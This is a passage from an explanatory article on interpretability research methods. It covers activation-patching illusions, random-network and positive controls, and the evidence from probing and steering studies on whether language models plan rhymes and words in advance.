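| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect vanished when the researchers left out the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. Copying the whole MLP state even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The MLP converts 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected from its output. In the main activations, all three patches had similar effects, so the direction there is a much better candidate for what the model uses.

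This may also explain why ROME can edit facts at layers where causal tracing shows little sign of them, as Hase and colleagues reported. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with interventions along single directions. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the edits' success scores all fell below 0.001.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Natural activations usually vary partly along directions that later layers ignore, so they regard these cases as a normal part of how networks represent things. They also argue that the test can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the toy network, unit e carries the signal, and its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which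 doesn't. By their calculation, patching with the first part alone keeps only 20% of the effect.

That figure depends on using the first part at its shortened length, but patching along a direction normally uses a length of 1. Rescaling the part to that length restores the whole effect, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss even larger. The state (−1, 0, −1) becomes (−1, 0.8, −0.6), and the output is 1.6 − 0.6 = +1. But the illusory direction has the same connected part after rescaling, so it passes the test too. The test therefore can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, which supports the broader objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the coordinates makes the two directions swap roles. They argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix separate components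 of the model. The test also gave clearly different results at the two places in GPT-2, so it is informative there.

A second objection is that the MLP direction hardly worked. It made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues call a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that a large percentage change in logit difference can reflect a tiny change in probability. If the probability of one of two names falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about 50%. But GPT-2 started with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Cutting that difference by 46.7% leaves odds of between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a substantial change for one direction in one component.

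Their objection to another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may just force one answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

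*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a check that doesn't depend on deciding which directions are dormant. It compares the effect of patching each trained direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction.

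In the toy network, patching c and d along (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 2, and patching them along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 2. These effects add exactly, so copying both units in full has no effect. In GPT-2's MLP, patching along one direction gives 46.7%, while copying the whole state gives −8%. Even the better direction, in the main activations, had a slightly larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%).

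Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of this excess to how researchers train the direction. Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction to make the new answer as likely as possible, with no penalty for exceeding the effect of a real change in the input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction for the sentiment of film reviews changed the output three times as much as switching the whole input did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess disappeared. Across 14 models, this change brought the effect just before the output close to that of switching the input.

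If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, training may therefore have inflated the result. The system may still use the direction, though, because two working mechanisms in the same component can oppose each other, and patching the whole component then hides the effects of both.

### Testing the method on a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in some of the salmon's brain regions seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% significance threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

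*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the equivalent problem in neural networks. In its example, a BERT model with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Some parts of the activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations, but the probe's success may be real, because a random network still passes on information about the words in its input, and a word such as "awful" is a good clue to sentiment. Similar success on a trained network therefore wouldn't show that training had taught it anything about sentiment.

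The paper recommends running the same analysis on networks with the same design but random weights. Suppose a probe for a feature with two equally common values scores 85% on the trained network and between 68% and 74% on 99 random ones. The trained network ranks first out of 100, which would happen 1% of the time if training made no difference. But it beats the best random network by only 11 points, compared with 35 points over guessing. In the paper, a test of this kind removed some false discoveries made with probes and substantially reduced the size of other effects. Researchers can also randomise just one block of layers or use a partly trained network, which helps show where the information comes from.

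Random networks are an even more useful control for interventions. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's layer-8 MLP with random ones, they could still find a direction there that changed the model's answers, and its effect was stronger than with the original weights. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the search for a direction must have created the apparent mechanism. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained language models also produced apparent mechanisms that the models had not learned.

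*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that beating a random network is still a weak test, because a method may find only one of several redundant mechanisms in a trained network.

### Checking that the method can detect an effect

A null result needs the opposite check, a positive control, in which the experimenter applies the method where it should work. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) ran several of these controls while studying Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on puzzles with multiple candidate answers. They wanted to know whether the model has already decided on an answer when a probe can read that answer during its written reasoning.

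Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. To check that the probe wasn't too weak, the researchers added the model's representation of the correct candidate to the activations and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 97.5% with the representation added at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. The probe could therefore detect even a fairly weak signal of this kind, though the model might represent its final answer in another form. In a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions, the probe failed to recover the added signal, so the researchers recorded that attempt as uninformative and redesigned it.

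They also tried steering the model by pushing the activations at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a different candidate. The push was 40% as long as the activation. As a positive control, they applied it where the model writes its final answer, since it should have been most likely to work there. It changed none of 400 answers. The code was working, since the same kind of push changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases at earlier positions. But because the positive control failed, they declared the steering test uninterpretable. Without that control, they could have mistaken the lack of effect for evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects.

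Finally, just before the model named one candidate, B, they replaced its entire layer-20 activation with one from another point in the same text. The table shows which candidate the model named next. C is the candidate whose activation they used in the main swap.

| Replacement state | Named C | Named B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.8% |
| From just before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
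| From just before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of matching size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The controls show that the candidate's identity matters, not just the size of the change. This isn't surprising, because the state just before a name has to carry whatever the model needs to write that name. The model's final answer changed in only 0.5% of swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. This doesn't show that the final answer is independent of the swapped state, because the researchers had no positive control showing that some change at those positions could alter the answer.

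## Weighing all the evidence: do language models plan ahead?

Every test described so far leaves some other explanation open. Combining tests can often deal with this, because one test may rule out an explanation that another cannot.

| Test | A positive result supports | Explanation that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the variable from the state | The state carries the information in a form the probe can use | The system never reads this copy, or a common cause affects both state and behaviour |
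| Removing the state does more harm than a matched removal | The behaviour depends on the state, at least in the short term | The state only keeps other parts working normally |
| Activating the state produces the predicted behaviour | Some path leads from the state to the behaviour | The system doesn't normally use that path |
| Swapping in the state from another input brings that input's behaviour | Differences in the state can produce the difference in behaviour | The swap opened a dormant path, or the state stands for something that usually accompanies the variable |
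| Behaviour follows one interpretation where the candidates predict different results | The state stands for that variable and not the others tested | An untested interpretation predicts the same results |

The results have to concern the same state in the same system. If a probe succeeds at one word of a text and steering succeeds at another, the probe may still have found a copy that the model doesn't use. Repeating a test also doesn't rule out an explanation that the test can't address, as with the unit that might represent either dogs or grass.

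### Criteria from memory research

Neuroscientists who study memory have set out in advance which results they would need. Stephen Martin and Richard Morris proposed four criteria for showing that the brain stores memories as changes in its synapses, the connections between neurons:

- **Detectability:** if an animal remembers an experience, some of its synapses should have changed.
- **Alteration before learning:** preventing those changes during the experience should impair the memory.
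- **Alteration after learning:** disturbing the changes later should alter the memory.
- **Mimicry:** creating the same changes artificially should make the animal act as if it remembered something that never happened.

These criteria correspond roughly to reading, removing and activating a state. Mimicry is the hardest to meet, because the experimenter has to reproduce the right pattern without the experience that normally creates it.

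Experiments on mice meet some of the criteria. Neurons switch on certain genes after a burst of activity, and researchers have bred mice in which this switch also labels the cell during a period the experimenter chooses. They can later look for the labelled cells, silence them or activate them with light. Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017), in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, review the results. (An engram is the physical trace of a memory.)

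| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Label amygdala cells active while a mouse learns to fear something | More of them than chance predicts are active again at recall | No such overlap in mice that received no shock |
| Make about 15% of amygdala cells more excitable, so that learning recruits them, then kill them | The fear memory disappears | Killing an equal number of random cells has no effect |
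| Silence the 6–9% of cells in the dentate gyrus (part of the hippocampus) that were active during learning | Encoding and recall both suffer | Silencing a similar share of random cells has no such effect |
| Activate the 4–6% of dentate gyrus cells that were active during learning | The mouse behaves as if it remembers | Activating most of the dentate gyrus impairs memory |

The second and third rows are good evidence of alteration after learning, because the random cells control for the amount of damage. The evidence for the other criteria is less direct. The labels mark cells that were active, not synapses that changed. Activating the cells brings back a memory of something that did happen, so it doesn't meet Martin and Morris's definition of mimicry.

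The results also depend on how much tissue the experimenter affects. Silencing the whole dentate gyrus impairs encoding but not recall, whereas silencing a small, well-chosen part of it impairs both. Denny and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask under what conditions an area is necessary, and they say that nobody has found a complete engram.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

A language model writes one token at a time, but its text often looks planned. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by giving it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes two ways a model could produce such a rhyme. It could improvise, choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose a candidate ending before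 the line begins and write towards it.

The Anthropic team used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates a model's MLPs using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the second line with "habit". When they instead suppressed a feature for the rhyming sound, it ended the line with "jaguar", as Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports.

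The words before the rhyme changed too. With "rabbit" suppressed, one version of the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". The team also injected words that didn't rhyme, such as "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

A couplet whose first line ends in "light" would almost never end in "green" by chance, so the injection clearly works. Together, the injection and suppression results come close to satisfying both alteration and mimicry. But the 70% figure is based only on the last word. One of the team's successful examples, "who tried to be helpful and green", doesn't lead up to its ending. The evidence that the model writes towards the word comes from a handful of lines. The team also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because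 the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some features. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

### Two conditions for planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) bases a definition of planning on the Anthropic result. A model plans if it has a representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write text that prepares for it (backward planning).

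They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But any model would write "is" next, whichever city it represented, so this example meets only the first condition.

One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose the article. Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it should have, and the two smallest always chose "a". In a similar task, small models that had correctly calculated that one dog was left still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they failed at verb agreement, not arithmetic.

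Hanna and Ameisen used a transcoder for each layer and found features for the upcoming noun that were active just before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where it had been wrong. Multiplying random active features by five did not help. Neither zeroing nor amplifying the noun features had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because the models predict "a" by default.

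To test the simpler explanation that the feature for "accountant" happens to raise the score of "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention while holding all the other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". This is good evidence for both conditions, although it shows planning only one word past the article.

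### The same two conditions applied to couplets

Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning in couplets. They suppressed the features for the original rhyming sound at the end of the first line and activated features for another sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the largest model rhymes correctly about 60% of the time.

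A test for backward planning compared the second lines that the models had written under steering with the original second lines. The last word was removed from each line, and the models finished it while being steered towards the new rhyme. If the steered lines had prepared for that rhyme, the models should have produced it more often after those lines than after the original ones. They produced it about equally often after both.

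Their circuit analysis suggests why. Near the end of the second line, certain features direct attention back to the end of the first, and the model copies the rhyming sound from there. A model that works this way can rhyme without planning most of the line. In a minority of couplets, though, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in ordinary stories, about 10% of the largest model's outputs contained the word, made sense and had the preceding words changed to fit it.

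Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single token, using 1.5 times the average difference in activations between lines with the new rhyming sound and lines with the old one. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The researchers found signs of backward planning in every model and call implicit planning universal.

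One test for backward planning removes the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then has the model complete what is left. With a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every", the model has no earlier line to rhyme with, so only the remaining words can lead it to the intended sound. The models chose a word with that sound more often than chance. When steering had changed the rhyme, the models completed the new lines with the new sound about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original sound.

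This test is more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's, which kept steering towards the new rhyme while the models finished both sets of lines. Strong steering can hide a small contribution from the words before it. When Hanna and Ameisen turned the steering off, the first line was still present and favoured the original rhyme. So their results don't rule out some backward planning.

Yet the positive result doesn't show planning over a whole line. In the four couplets Maar and colleagues analysed in detail, the steered and original lines diverged only two to five words before the end. For example, "every trick" became "sun and rain". That fits the short-range planning Hanna and Ameisen found. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect in these examples, and they usually mattered only towards the end of a line.

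The steering vector may carry meaning as well as sound. Many words that end in "-ight" relate to light and darkness. A vector built from lines ending in these words could make a model write about brightness, which would lead naturally to "light" without any plan to rhyme. Maar and colleagues give an example in which steering changes the end of a line to "bathed in a golden light". Using rhyming words with unrelated meanings would help separate the effect of meaning from that of sound.

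### Where the information is, and where it matters

Steering at the last word of the first line may also make the model treat the line as ending in a different word, which would change the rhyme even if the model were improvising. An effect from steering at the newline is more informative because the newline has no sound of its own, so any information there about the rhyme must have come from elsewhere.

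In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in three families of open models. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, on average about eight tokens before the model wrote it. The newline carried much more information about the rhyme than the tokens after it, especially in the larger models. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than predictions from word frequency, so this kind of anticipation seems to depend on the task.

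They then patched each position with activations from a prompt that ended in another word, for example "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the model's line rhymed with the other word when they replaced the activations at every layer.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

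Probes could decode the rhyme at the newline in the largest model of each family, but changing the newline activation changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. Around layer 30 of that model, swapping activations at the last word stopped changing the rhyme, and swapping them at the newline began to change it. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. Changing only the route through these heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with a peak of 63% when they replaced the whole newline activation at one layer. The same intervention on random heads had no effect.

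The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. But steering by Ma and Rui gave the same pattern, and Maar and colleagues independently found strong newline effects only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma2 9B, so the location of the effect in Gemma-3-27B is fairly well established. It is less clear what the state represents. The swap shows that the newline passes on the sound to rhyme with, whereas the features in Claude represented specific words. Ma and Rui also didn't test whether the words before the rhyme had adapted to it.

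The failed swaps in the other models don't prove that those models never plan. Later tokens could still get the original rhyme directly from the last word, so the state at the newline might contribute to the outcome without being enough to change it alone. The results do show that being able to read a rhyme at the newline is not evidence of a plan there.

Two attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result on small models show how much the position of the intervention matters. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) suppressed the features for one rhyme in Gemma 2 2B and injected "around" at each of 31 tokens in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 everywhere except at the last token, where it rose to 0.457. Jacopin first presented this peak as a replication. According to a July 2026 correction, the newline has no causal effect in these models and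 the peak is at the final token of the prompt. *Planning or Improvisation?* also found the peak at the final token in all 247 cases with a detectable effect, across seven combinations of model and transcoder.

In Jacopin's example, the prompt contains almost the whole last line, so its final token comes just before the rhyme. Pushing a model towards a word there would work just as well if the model were improvising. The peak has the same shape as Anthropic's, but because of its position it isn't evidence of planning.

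### Anticipating a story

Couplets are short and have a fixed rule, unlike stories. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for anticipation in 2,000 stories written by four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They used another language model to divide the stories into 23,355 events and label each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world. They then trained probes on the models' activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events.

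In every model, the probes predicted at least the next four events better than guesses based on how common each label was. But the text itself gives clues about what will happen. A quarrel, for example, makes a reconciliation or a break more likely. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on numerical summaries of the text so far, and the probes reliably beat these only for the next event. Their success on later events could reflect what the text already makes likely rather than a decision about how the story will continue.

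They also steered the models along the direction that a probe used to predict events between characters. In OLMo-3.1-32B, a strong push one way raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and the opposite push lowered it by 24. In Gemma-4-31B, the model with the most accurate probes, pushing neither way worked as intended, and strong pushes damaged the stories.

Even the success in OLMo doesn't show that the model had planned its events. Jung and colleagues intervened at every token, so they may have made each event more social as the model wrote it. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show that a state at the end of one event determines the next event.

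Hanna and Ameisen ran a more local test on a simpler task, asking models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe at the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well. But when they replaced all the activations at that token with those from another prompt, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time. They suspect the models weren't planning, since a phrase such as "a small, curious" could introduce many animals. Information at earlier tokens might still have determined the choice, but the state the probe read had little control over it.

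### Planning or a by-product?

A model may carry information about later words only because the same information helps it choose the current one. Wu, Morris and Levine call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). The alternative, pre-caching, is that the model computes something useless for the current word because it will help with later ones.

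They separated the two by changing how models learn. Ordinarily, an error on a later word also adjusts the computation at earlier words, because later words draw on those earlier states. Wu and colleagues cut this connection to train "myopic" models, which could still read earlier states but had no incentive to prepare them for later use. They then compared versions of GPT-2 by their average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy:

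| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier words | 5.33 |

Access to earlier words lowers the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93, about 94% as much, with myopic training, which removes any incentive to prepare for later words. In an artificial task that a small network could hardly solve without preparing values in advance (pre-caching), ordinary training succeeded and myopic training mostly failed. So transformers can learn to pre-cache, but a small language model doesn't gain much from it. The gain from pre-caching grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

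Many of the results above, including successful probes, are compatible with the breadcrumbs hypothesis. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a probe may recover possible continuations from a state because the state describes the present situation, because the model has worked out what could follow, or because the probe learned to reconstruct them. Steering effects on later words don't refute the hypothesis either, since later computation also uses breadcrumbs.

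Even a myopic model would have a reason to represent "accountant" before writing "an", because predicting "an" requires anticipating the noun. The representation still counts as a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which concerns what a state does when the model runs, whereas Wu and colleagues ask why training produced it. A state can arise because it helps predict the current word and still make the model write towards a later one.

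The newline results are the strongest evidence against the breadcrumbs hypothesis. At the newline, Claude represents candidate words for the end of the next line, and five heads in Gemma-3-27B carry the rhyme sound there for later use. Yet a model hardly needs to represent "rabbit" to begin a line with "His", and the sound of "fright" is little help in predicting "and". This looks like preparation, but it isn't conclusive, because the ending might slightly improve the prediction of the first word. A direct test would be to train a myopic version of such a model and check whether the newline still controlled the rhyme.

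### How strong a claim, and for which models?

The evidence supports different claims about different models.

| Model | What it represents in advance | Do the words before it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Specific rhyming words, at the newline, in about half of the poems examined | Yes, in a few published lines |
| Gemma-3-27B | The rhyming sound, at the newline | Probably, over the last few words |
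| Qwen3-14B | The next noun, just before its article; the rhyming sound, at the end of the first line | Yes for articles and some short phrases; little sign of it over a whole line |
| Llama-3.1-70B | The rhyming sound, at the last word of the first line | Not tested in these studies |

We can reasonably say that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before the line begins and writes towards it. The main doubts are how often it does this and whether the adaptation seen in individual lines is typical. The evidence suggests that Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyming sound early, but not that it chooses the word early. The Qwen results support a claim of planning over a word or a short phrase. None of the evidence shows that the four storytelling models plan their plots.

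Size doesn't explain all the differences. Planning improved with size within the Qwen family, but Llama-3.1-70B did not use the newline and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did. The task matters too. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) asked a model to write, for example, a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets of up to ten words, almost all its sentences were exactly the right length. The model must reach a given word at a given position, but the prompt supplies that word, so success doesn't show that a model would choose one for itself.

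Gemma-3-27B is the best model in which to seek stronger evidence, because its weights are public and the route through the newline is known. Researchers could change the rhyme through only the five heads that Ma and Rui identified, then remove the first line and the final word, as Maar and colleagues did. If the remaining words still favoured the new rhyme, and the rhyming words had no shared topic, both halves of the claim would hold for the same state in the same model.
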